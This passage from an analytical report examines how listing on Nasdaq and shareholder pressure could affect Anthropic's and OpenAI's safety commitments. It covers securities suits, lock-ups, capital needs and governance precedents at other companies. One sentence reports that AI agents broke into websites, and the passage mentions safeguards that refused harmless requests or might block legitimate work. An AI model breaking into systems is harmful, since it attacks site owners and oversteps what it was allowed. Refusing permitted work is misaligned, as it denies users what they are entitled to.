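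Some shareholders may also be able to sue over the Trust's own conduct. Under the original trust agreement, the company could enforce the agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough of the equity for long enough. If that holding period still applied after the listing, people who bought shares on Nasdaq would have to wait before they could sue. Even then, they could sue only if the trustees broke the agreement's rules.

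OpenAI's position is more awkward because all nine of OpenAI Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's board. If the Group, once listed, paid the Foundation $10 billion to surrender its Class N shares, those directors would owe loyalty to both buyer and seller. The Group could add two outside directors to form a committee, or put the deal to a vote of its other shareholders. If the Foundation held 20% of all votes and Microsoft 21%, Microsoft would have about 26% of the votes with the Foundation excluded.

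Listing would also give the Group's directors a new defence. Under Section 144, courts presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board finds the director independent under the exchange's rules, including independent of the controller if the controller has an interest in the deal. A plaintiff needs substantial and specific facts to overcome that presumption. A court might find that sitting on both boards is enough.

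If the Foundation instead gave up control for nothing, the Group's investors would have no reason to complain.

### Suits over what the company said

Investors' strongest claims concern false or misleading company statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can recover losses if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care.

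Damages could not exceed the roughly $93.5 billion that buyers paid in Anthropic's public offering. If someone exposed a falsehood and the shares fell to $60, investors who bought at the offer price could claim $23 a share, or about $26 billion if all of them sued. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

A person suing under this law must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case about the messaging company Slack. This is easy while all the stock on the market comes from the offering. It will become harder for people who buy on Nasdaq once insiders' shares start trading there too, which could happen from 15 December.

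Later statements fall under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. That law also covered Anthropic's private share sales. A listing makes class actions practical because courts presume that investors in an efficient market rely on public information reflected in the price.

Anthropic could therefore face claims for billions of dollars over how it describes its safety work, but failing to do that work would rarely lead to damages under the balancing duty. Suppose the company told investors that it completed a particular assessment before every release, then skipped one to meet a launch date. People who had bought shares would have a plausible case if the price fell when the truth came out, but they would have no loss to claim if investors liked the faster release and the price rose.

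Vague promises carry less legal risk than precise ones. Goldman Sachs's investors sued over statements such as its claim that clients' interests always came first. An appeals court ended their class action in 2023 because it found too weak a link between such general statements and the later fall in the share price. Dario Amodei's promise not to bend to business or political pressure would probably also be too general to support such a suit. Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in its 2004 prospectus, was never legally binding, as the ABC News article noted.

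Lawyers therefore have reason to write general promises and thorough warnings. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counted more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's S-1, including "existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing says little about risks to people who aren't investors, and proposed a second prospectus for the public, which securities law does not require.

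Mowshowitz thought the filing downplayed the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety in order to make the company sound normal. He also read it as ruling out a slowdown in frontier development unless the rest of the industry slowed too. Legal caution or a wish to sell shares could explain this language. An investor told in advance that Anthropic will not slow down alone cannot later claim that the company hid this.

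Liability can still make companies more candid about facts. A company may mislead investors if it describes a safety failure as a mere possibility after one has happened, so its lawyers have a reason to ask the safety staff what has gone wrong. PBCs must also report to shareholders at least every two years on their public benefit, including their objectives, their standards for measuring progress and factual results. Anthropic's board can choose lenient standards, but publishing false results would be unwise.

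No shareholder appears to have sued over Anthropic's offering by early December 2026. The shares still closed above the offer price on 20 November, so investors who bought in the offering had no loss to recover then.

### Clauses that could keep investors out of court

SpaceX shows how much a company can restrict shareholder suits. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) lists conditional mandatory arbitration, a ban on class actions and a waiver of jury trials among its terms. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*, the bylaws assign every dispute to the Texas Business Court and send any that court cannot hear to arbitration. Only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, so fraud claims under that act go to arbitration, where each investor must proceed alone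 and few would pursue a loss of several hundred dollars.

SpaceX relied on Texas corporate law. In June, Kyle Seeley of the New York State Common Retirement Fund said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) that avoiding Texas would address many concerns about the next two AI offerings. Anthropic stayed in Delaware. Since 2015, Delaware has barred companies from keeping suits over directors' duties out of its courts or making shareholders who lose such suits pay the company's legal fees. The same rules protect claims against controllers and suits over how directors balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests.

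Delaware law on securities claims is less settled. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a charter can require claims under the Securities Act of 1933 to go to federal court, according to Davis Polk's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Exclusive Federal Forum Provisions for Securities Act Litigation* (2020). Such clauses are now common, and Anthropic probably has one. They let companies avoid fighting the same case in both state and federal court, but shareholders can still bring class actions.

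A 2025 addition to Delaware law requires clauses covering these outside claims to let shareholders sue in at least one court in the state. Many lawyers read this as a ban on mandatory arbitration. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that it is not, because the statute never mentions arbitration.

Anthropic filed five charter and bylaw documents with its S-1. Rijo's account of the exhibits focuses on chip financing and voting, and no report has described an arbitration clause or a ban on class actions. SpaceX's terms drew enough attention that someone would probably have noticed a similar clause at Anthropic. OpenAI could still add such a clause when it rewrites its charter for an offering, and investors would have little chance to challenge it in court before buying shares.

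## Pressure from the share price, capital needs and staff shareholdings

If Anthropic's board held back a finished model for three months and the shares fell by a fifth, no outside shareholder could reverse the decision, and a lawsuit over it would probably fail. But new stock would raise less money, employees' shares would be worth less, and executives would have to explain the lost revenue to analysts. Whether this would make the board less willing to delay the next model depends on how much the company needs a high share price, and Anthropic does not currently need one to pay its bills.

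### Selling more stock

Anthropic has promised to spend far more money than it has. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that future leases alone come to $417 billion.

Only about $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering and expected to keep about $117 billion from it. Together that is roughly $248 billion, more than three times that year's commitments. The other $650 billion or so has to come from future revenue or new financing.

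A short delay to a model would barely reduce Anthropic's cash. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz. If a delay had prevented another quarter of growth at that rate, Anthropic would have lost about $7.6 billion in revenue, equal to 3% of its cash. A pause of a year or more would be much harder to sustain, because Anthropic would still owe rent on its data centres even without a new model.

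A low share price would also make raising money by issuing stock more expensive, but not prohibitively so. Raising $20 billion at $83 a share would take about 241 million new shares, or 1.8% of those outstanding, and at half that price it would take 3.6%. Existing owners' stakes would be diluted, while the founders and the Trust would keep all their votes.

Lenders and landlords may react before shareholders do. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argued that the companies building for Anthropic watch its credit rating more closely than its share price. According to a companion article by Cape Fear Advisors, one vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If a long pause made lenders doubt Anthropic's revenue, the next deal of this kind would cost more. A private Anthropic would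 face the same problem, although a listed company's quarterly accounts let lenders see trouble sooner.

Some of the commitments are flexible. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore cut $15 billion a year in costs if a pause reduced its needs. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, could also take the capacity away.

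Pausing the use of AI to improve AI might hurt the share price more than any other decision. Mowshowitz read the S-1 as making this work Anthropic's core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the work fails. Many safety researchers regard the same work as the most dangerous part of AI development. If the board stopped it, investors would lose much of what they thought they had bought.

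### When staff and founders can sell

Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). A later fall in the share price would not reduce those proceeds. Each founder still holds around 240 million shares, so a $10 move in the price changes a founder's paper wealth by about $2.4 billion. They have pledged to give most of that wealth away, which weakens their personal motive to keep the price high, but a lower price would still leave them less to donate.

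Employees have proportionally more to lose from a fall in the share price. NPR estimates that they hold $44 million each on average, so a 20% fall would reduce the average holding by almost $9 million. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) set out when the lock-ups on insiders' shares end.

| Date | Shares that become eligible for sale |
| --- | --- |
| First trading day | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
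| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

Later releases follow each set of results until all the stock is free to trade. The December and January releases include nonvoting Class N shares as well as Class A, so staff do not own all the shares released.

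The largest release of locked-up shares comes just after Anthropic's first annual results as a listed company. A model delay announced in the weeks before would hurt employees shortly before many of them could sell. Employees have no formal say over model releases, but they run the safety tests, write the reports that executives read and may vote on one of the Trust's directors. Managers would know this when they planned the announcement. Insider trading law complicates holding the news back, because staff who knew of an important unannounced delay could not legally sell.

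The same prospectus figures change some estimates of voting power. Anthropic had about 7.73 billion Class A shares outstanding after the offering. An estimate of 12 billion, derived from the $1.5 trillion valuation, includes shares that holders of options and share awards have not yet received. Based on the 7.73 billion figure, the shares sold to the public carried about 7% of the general vote from the start, enough to meet FTSE Russell's 5% minimum without an exception. The founders hold about a fifth of Class A shares, so even without help from staff they could block a vote to end the Trust, which requires 85%.

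### The cost of hiring

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in stock. An engineer's 10,000 unvested shares are worth $1 million at $100 a share and $600,000 at $60. To make up the difference, the company would have to grant another 6,667 shares, which would dilute other shareholders. Otherwise, a rival can offer the engineer more. If Anthropic's share price stayed low after it delayed a model for safety reasons, it could therefore lose the people it needs to build that model and some of the people who test it.

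Dropping the delay could drive away other staff. A researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, a site that covers the industry. He resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, of acting irresponsibly. He thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Some of Anthropic's recruits care mostly about the mission and others mostly about the money, and the board can learn only about the second group from the share price.

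### Suppliers who own shares

Amazon profits from Anthropic both by selling it cloud services and by owning its shares. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes an April 2026 agreement under which Amazon committed up to $25 billion more in equity and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud service over ten years. Amazon's older convertible notes became 1.84 billion shares, so a $10 change in the share price changes their value by $18.4 billion. A delay that cut demand for computing could reduce both Amazon's cloud revenue and the value of its stake.

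Amazon holds nonvoting stock, so it could influence a release only through its contracts. It invested $5 billion in new equity at once, and up to $20 billion more depends on milestones. If those milestones measure sales or usage, a long release delay could postpone the money. Other suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautioned that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

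The listing probably reduced suppliers' leverage over Anthropic. Before it, few investors other than the technology giants could invest $10 billion or more at once. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* argued that public money would reduce Anthropic's reliance on single backers such as Google and Amazon. Google can no longer withhold the $10 billion it paid at the offering if Anthropic misses a condition. Anthropic could now refuse a supplier's demand and still pay its bills for several years.

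The new shareholders do not have a single view to impose either. Thousands of funds would have to sell at roughly the same time to send a message that Google could once have delivered directly.

### Quarterly results

Anthropic has not yet reported results as a listed company, so its executives have not taken questions on an earnings call. Its first results will cover the year to 31 December 2026. Analysts at the banks that sold the shares customarily wait about 25 days before publishing, so their first reports are due in mid-December.

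Investors already expect fast growth. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell about 4% on news that third-quarter revenue had grown 45% in three months. He blamed, among other things, rivals' progress, users' dislike of several Claude models and restrictions on how long customers' data stays on file.

When a listed company delays a release, revenue moves from one quarter to the next, and its quarterly report publicly disappoints investors. Executives could avoid this by finishing the tests sooner, releasing the model to a few large customers or loosening safeguards that reduce usage. These choices are less visible than abandoning a policy, and the executives may also believe, sometimes correctly, that the extra weeks of testing were unnecessary.

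### Why public ownership might help

Anthropic warned buyers about its governance in the prospectus, describing it as "novel" on the S-1's cover and setting out its balancing duty. Mowshowitz headed one part of his notes "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's legal form could lead some investors to discount the stock. Investors who objected could stay away, and those who bought should have allowed for some costly decisions in the price they paid. An expected delay should therefore lower the share price less than an unexpected one.

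This argument works only if buyers understood how large the costs might be. If Mowshowitz is right that the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, investors have priced in lower costs than the trustees might one day ask them to bear, and would be shocked by the first expensive delay.

Public ownership also makes it riskier to drop a commitment quietly, since Anthropic must describe its business and can be sued over what it says. The State of AI pointed out that if a company describes the dangers in the terms its own staff use, plaintiffs, short sellers and hostile senators can quote the document, but if it describes them more mildly, it may be accused of hiding what it knew.

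### Altman's reasons for waiting

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety when he ruled out a listing in 2026. He told an interviewer that it was the wrong time "given everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI had much to do, including "meeting this moment of what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that the company felt no pressure to list and was happy to wait. That month, AI agents that had broken into websites were alarming researchers and executives, and Altman was talking about a pact between companies to slow development.

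Those reasons concern timing. He came closer to discussing governance when he defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", meaning its division between a nonprofit and a company. He said OpenAI must be free to choose what is "not obviously in the interest" of its business and shareholders. But he gave this as the reason for having the Foundation, which would keep its powers after a listing. He did not argue that public shareholders would prevent such decisions, or propose changing the structure before OpenAI went public.

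Altman's emphasis on safety also came late. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, noted that 2027 had been the likely listing date for months and counted at least three explanations: valuation, readiness and safety. In June, Altman had reportedly been holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, and SpaceX's shares had just dropped after a strong start. Stan accepted that the safety explanation could still be true. Altman may well have had several reasons, but a company that timed its listing by price would also have waited.

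The stock market can affect OpenAI before it lists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) describes Anthropic's listing as a benchmark for OpenAI's. A slump in Anthropic's shares could lower what private investors will pay for OpenAI's shares, even if OpenAI had done nothing to cause it.

### Changes that came before the listing

Anthropic weakened its most important safety promise in February 2026, nine months before its shares traded. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if a model passed certain danger thresholds before the matching safeguards were ready. The revised policy turned key safety objectives from hard commitments into public goals. *Longitudinal review*, published on a website critical of Anthropic, called this "policy drift under competitive pressure". It also reported the company's own explanation, that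 parts of its earlier approach had not worked.

The listing cannot have caused the change directly, because Anthropic had no public shareholders and did not submit its draft filing until June. Preparation for a listing might have contributed. By April the press was reporting that Anthropic planned to go public that year, and a company that expects to sell stock has reason to remove a promise that could halt its business. But competition explains the change just as well, because a company that paused would let its rivals get ahead whoever owned it.

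In April of the same year, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release as too dangerous, the first time it had publicly done so. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to list, but one that could benefit it in the long run. Investors may see a model too powerful to sell as proof that its maker is ahead of its competitors.

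Five months later, Anthropic was courting customers with looser safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's updated models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. At the time, OpenAI was warning that its own new safeguards might block legitimate work. Anthropic's change is weak evidence of commercial pressure on safety, because users had complained that the earlier models refused harmless requests, and a more accurate filter would also intervene less often. The figures do not separate false alarms from justified interventions.

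Also in September, Dario Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models. Weeks later, Anthropic filed an S-1 that, on Mowshowitz's reading, ruled out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the serious test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered in an Associated Press story, which ABC News carried, whether competition from Chinese open models would make the American companies reconsider their guardrails. That competition would also affect a private company.

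### Trading since 19 November

Anthropic's shares have moved so much since the debut that they give its managers little useful guidance.

| Date | Share price | Reported background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November | Closed at $88.91 | A wider sell-off in AI stocks |
| 24 November | Fell to $75.61, closed at $81.91 | No clear cause |
| 30 November | Closed at $106.45, up almost 16% on the day | Gains across the US market |
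| 3 December | Reached a record $123.18 | News about AI and cryptography |

Reuters' *Anthropic's Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described the stock as a widely used proxy for AI investment. Its price is therefore a poor measure of any one company decision. On 24 November, Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear reason for the fall. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reported that analysts at three brokerages remained positive.

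Moadel (2026) suggested in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* that Anthropic's governance and the shares due to come onto the market might explain why it lagged other AI stocks in its first week. Governance seems the less likely cause. Buyers had known the governance terms since October and still paid $111.50 when trading opened, and the terms had not changed when the shares recovered. The lock-up dates were also public, but investors can grow more worried about them as they approach.

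The shares then rose during a debate about proposals to slow some AI development, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Investors either did not expect a slowdown or did not think it would hurt Anthropic much.

Safety news has not obviously hurt the price either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that the record high on 3 December came as investors weighed an industry push for stronger encryption and US agencies' assurance that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. If investors treat evidence of dangerous capability as evidence of commercial strength, they will reward companies for building such models and punish them only for holding them back. One day's trading in a rising market cannot establish that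 investors think this way. Anthropic has not announced a costly delay since it listed, so the most important evidence, how the price responds to one, is still missing.

### The Public Benefit Fund

A month before the offering, Anthropic set up the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, whose wealth depends on the share price. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. The money could go to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

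By 3 December the stock had traded as low as $73.85 and as high as $123.18, which valued the Fund's 846.8 million shares at about $63 billion and $104 billion. The difference is more than almost any charity in the world gives away in a year.

The Fund gives the public a share of the profits if Anthropic succeeds, but it does not restrain how the company pursues that success, and it ties one part of the mission to rapid growth. A director who wants to release a model early could argue that waiting would take money from displaced workers. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant creates a similar temptation, but the Foundation is a separate charity supervised by two attorneys general. Anthropic's Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, a form it chose for flexibility. As of October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic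 Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

### What pressure would look like

The clearest sign of market pressure would be testing times that change with the financial calendar. Anthropic might spend fewer weeks on safety testing when a quarter is about to end, or it might revise a safety policy soon after a sharp fall in its shares. To tell such a pattern from chance, outsiders would need data from several releases, including the dates when testing began, which companies do not always publish. The evaluators with employee-like access are better placed to notice a changed schedule and ask why.

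Executives' pay would offer earlier evidence. Anthropic must describe it before its first annual meeting, probably in 2027. Bonuses that depended on revenue or the share price but not on safety would give the people who plan releases a direct reason to avoid delays. The trustees could object through their directors, and whether they did would also be informative.

Until OpenAI's shares begin trading, comparing it with Anthropic can help show whether shareholder pressure is affecting Anthropic's decisions. Both companies face the same rivals, the same customers and much the same regulation, so if both loosened a safeguard in the same month, competition would be the likelier cause. Shareholder pressure would be a more plausible cause if only Anthropic loosened one, shortly before reporting its financial results. The comparison is rough because OpenAI already has investors to please and is preparing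 for its own listing.

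## Listed companies already controlled by foundations, trusts or founders

Foundations, trusts and founders at other listed companies have usually kept control even when investors disliked how they used it. There is much less evidence that they have used it to protect a mission when doing so significantly hurt the company. Examples of control under pressure include Novo Nordisk, Hershey and the New York Times for foundations and trusts, and Palantir and Meta for founders. At Etsy, investors had the votes, and the outcome was roughly what Anthropic's and OpenAI's special shares are supposed to prevent.

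### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charity that funds health and science, controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation reports holding more than 25% of the company's shares and more than 70% of the votes (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). The company lost more than half its market value between mid-2024 and October 2025.

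Novo Nordisk's board wanted to add a few directors and keep most of the others, while the Foundation wanted a much larger change. The board gave way on 21 October, citing the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes" in a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Seven directors, including the chair and vice chair, stepped down at a special meeting on 14 November (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Only one of the eight directors elected by shareholders remained, along with the four elected by employees. Fortune (2025) quoted an observer with nearly 20 years' experience who could not recall such a large change at once, especially at a company of that size.

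Lars Rebien Sørensen, the chair of the Novo Nordisk Foundation and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also became the company's chair. He promised to consider the interests of all shareholders and to hear the minority's views. Minority shareholders held less than 30% of the votes, so they could not outvote the Foundation, and those who disagreed with it could only sell their shares.

Sørensen said he wanted to support a new chief executive and help the company regain its growth, which most other investors presumably wanted too. The case shows that a mission body can replace a board quickly, but it offers little evidence about whether one would do so to slow a company down.

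When OpenAI's reorganisation closed, its Foundation held a 26% economic stake, almost the same as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's. But Novo Nordisk's chair at the time of the dispute, Helge Lund, did not sit on the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board, so the two boards could disagree openly. A similar dispute is hard to imagine at OpenAI, where nine of the eleven Foundation directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Anthropic's trustees are independent enough of the company for such a dispute, but they could replace only four of its seven directors.

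### Hershey's trust tries to sell

In 2002 the Milton Hershey School Trust, a charity that pays for a boarding school for poor children, tried to give up control of the chocolate maker Hershey, but a state official stopped it. The trust owned roughly 30% of the company's shares and controlled over 75% of the votes, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008). More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey stock, and the trustees wanted to spread the risk.

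News of the plan on 25 July lifted the share price from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to stop the sale, arguing that layoffs and plant closures would harm the local community. He was running for governor, and his office had earlier urged the same trustees to diversify. A judge granted an injunction, although legal experts told reporters that it would probably be overturned on appeal. On 17 September the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid, including a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. The shares closed the next day at $65.00.

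After adjusting for ordinary market movements, Klick and Sitkoff found that Hershey's shares rose more than 25% on the first news of a possible sale and fell nearly 12% when the trustees abandoned it. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders $2.7 billion and the school's trust about $850 million. These figures come from one company and don't include the value of the jobs Fisher said he was protecting, but they suggest that the trust had been a poor owner from investors' point of view. Decades earlier, a Hershey chief executive was so worried about losing the school's income that he rationed chocolate during the post-war boom instead of building more factories.

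Outside shareholders had no vote on any of this, and their position has hardly changed. The trust also blocked a deal with Cadbury in 2007 and kept Hershey from bidding for Cadbury in 2010, according to Fortune (2016). In December 2024 it rejected an offer from the snack maker Mondelez as too low, according to Bloomberg's *Hershey’s Main Owner Rejects Mondelez’s Offer as Too Low* (2024). PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY* reproduces a shareholder proposal that asked Hershey to publish its vote counts separately for each share class. The trust held 78.8% of the votes at the time.

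Hershey is the best precedent for the attorney general's role at OpenAI. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Fisher, won his injunction 12 days after asking for it, so the 21 days' notice California would get before the Foundation gave up control could be enough time to seek a court order. Pennsylvania's legislature then went further than California has, requiring trustees in this position to notify the attorney general before selling control and, if he objects, to prove that the sale is necessary. Ten of the Hershey trust's 17 trustees also left, including all seven who had voted for the sale.

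Fisher's motive is less encouraging, since he ran television advertisements claiming to have saved over 6,000 Hershey jobs. An attorney general might defend the Foundation's control of OpenAI because voters care about jobs or tax revenue in California, but might not act over a safety question that voters had never heard of. No state official has a similar agreement with Anthropic.

### Two newspaper families

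Lichtenberg counted the New York Times among the models for Anthropic's share classes. A trust of the Ochs-Sulzberger family owns nearly all of the newspaper company's Class B stock, which elects about 70% of the directors. The trust is meant to keep the paper independent. It will end 21 years after the last of certain family members alive in 1990 dies, so it could last into the next century.

Public shareholders elect the other 30% of the board, and no one has a founder share that can outvote them for those seats. In 2007 a Morgan Stanley fund manager campaigned against the two-class structure, and holders of about 42% of the public stock withheld their votes from the directors. The family refused to change anything, and Morgan Stanley sold its stake that autumn. The next year two hedge funds won two board seats in a settlement. The company kept the newspaper through the financial crisis,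 but it suspended its dividend and borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at a very high interest rate.

The Bancroft family, which controlled about 64% of the votes in Dow Jones, publisher of the Wall Street Journal, made a different choice in the same year as the Morgan Stanley campaign. The Bancrofts had long presented themselves as guardians of the company's independence. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered $60 a share, roughly 65% above the market price, and although some of the family held out, enough accepted for the sale to go through.

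The Bancrofts owned about a quarter of the company, so they personally stood to make a lot of money from a high bid. Such a bid could not tempt Anthropic's trustees in this way, because their stock pays nothing. The OpenAI Foundation's directors would not receive the proceeds of a sale either, but the charity would, and they could persuade themselves that the money would do more good than keeping control.

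Anthropic's Trust is in a weaker position than the Sulzberger family trust in one respect. Scattered public investors elect the directors whom the family trust does not choose, whereas the founders choose three of Anthropic's directors.

### Palantir and Meta

Palantir's founders, Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and Stephen Cohen, hold special stock whose votes rise or fall to give them together just under half of the total, an arrangement Anthropic imitated. It has no end date, and none of them has to work at the company, but the three must together keep a minimum holding. That minimum was set at 100 million shares when Palantir listed in 2020, which is roughly 4% of the company today.

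Anthropic's founders face the reverse of Palantir's conditions, since they may give up almost all their stock but must stay at the company. Palantir's rule at least ensures that the people in control lose money when the shares fall.

Palantir's shares fell by more than 80% between early 2021 and the end of 2022, but its chief executive, Alex Karp, stayed in charge. If the founders had not had special voting rights, activist investors would very likely have called for his removal. Shareholders who held on later made many times their money. The founders have also given up a large market on principle, though one Palantir had never entered: when the company listed, it told investors that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party.

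Meta is the better test of whether investors can influence someone who cannot be outvoted. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes. In October 2022, after the shares had lost most of their value in about a year, the investment firm Altimeter published an open letter asking him to cut staff by a fifth and cap spending on virtual reality. He could have ignored the letter, but within weeks he dismissed 11,000 people, about 13% of the staff, and he cut another 10,000 jobs the next year. He kept investing in virtual reality, and that division's operating loss grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023.

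Zuckerberg's response supports the view that the share price would influence Anthropic's founders and trustees. It also suggests a limit to that influence, since he gave way on costs but protected the project he cared about most. Much would depend on whether Anthropic's leaders saw a long safety test as an expense they could cut or as a central part of their work.

Meta also shows why the timing of a founder share matters. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, planned to issue nonvoting stock so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth and keep control. Shareholders sued in Delaware, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. Anthropic's founders arranged before the listing to be able to keep control even if they give away most of their wealth.

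### Mission companies without a controller

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, listed in 2015 with one vote per share and no controlling trust or founder. It held a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies' social and environmental conduct. In 2017 a small investment firm, Black-and-White Capital, attacked its spending, and the private equity firm TPG and the investment firm Dragoneer bought larger stakes. The board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with one of its own members, and Etsy cut more than a fifth of its staff within about two months. Later that year it let the certificate lapse, because keeping it would have required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation.

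Etsy's directors knew that the investors could win a vote, so the investors never had to. Over the next two years Etsy's shares rose to several times their earlier price, so shareholders had little reason for regret. The marketplace survived, and the company gave up little besides its generous way of operating. The same could not happen at Anthropic today unless the founders or the Trust agreed.

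Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, is a more reassuring example. Its shareholders voted overwhelmingly in 2021 to make it a public benefit corporation (PBC). It had listed in 2013 with unequal voting rights, but those expired on schedule after ten years. Every share now has one vote, and the company remains a PBC. However, its public benefit, making the industries it serves more productive and creating good jobs, seldom conflicts with selling software. Investors could easily vote to end its PBC status, but they have had no reason to.

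### How companies with unequal votes perform

Ordinary investors who bought shares in founder-controlled companies have done reasonably well on average, at least for three years. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, compiled 9,253 US offerings from 1980 to 2024, of which 924 had more than one class of stock. He measured each company's return from the first day's close for three years, or until the end of 2025 for the newest companies, and compared it with the return of a listed firm of similar size and valuation.

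| Companies going public | Number | Average three-year return against a similar firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, unequal votes | 309 | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | −2.4 points |
| Other, unequal votes | 615 | −12.1 points |
| Other, one class | 5,304 | −13.8 points |

Almost the whole advantage comes from technology. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) found worse results among companies closer to Anthropic in size. It tracked the 63 US companies that raised at least $1 billion when they listed between 2011 and 2021, following them to the end of 2025. The median company whose controller had more votes than its stake would carry under equal voting lagged the market by 22.4 points a year, against 16 points for the median company with one class of shares. The gap was wider when companies were compared with their own sectors, at 23.7 points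 against 8.4. Nearly four in five of the companies with unequal votes fell more than 70% from their peak at some point, compared with half of the others.

Both results can be true because Ritter reports averages, which a few enormous winners pull up, while MSCI reports the median company. Only four of MSCI's 30 companies with unequal votes beat the market, including Meta. Ritter's figure is more useful to someone who owns every new listing through an index fund, and MSCI's to someone buying a single stock. But MSCI's sample is small, and many of its companies listed near the market's peak in 2020 and 2021.

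### What happens as companies age

The benefit of founder control seems to fade over time. In *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 US companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with unequal voting rights to companies of similar industry, size and profitability that had one class of shares. They compared the two groups using Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. At the end of the first year, the average was 3.20 for companies with unequal votes and 2.81 for the others. This advantage lasted about six years, then became a discount of about 0.2.

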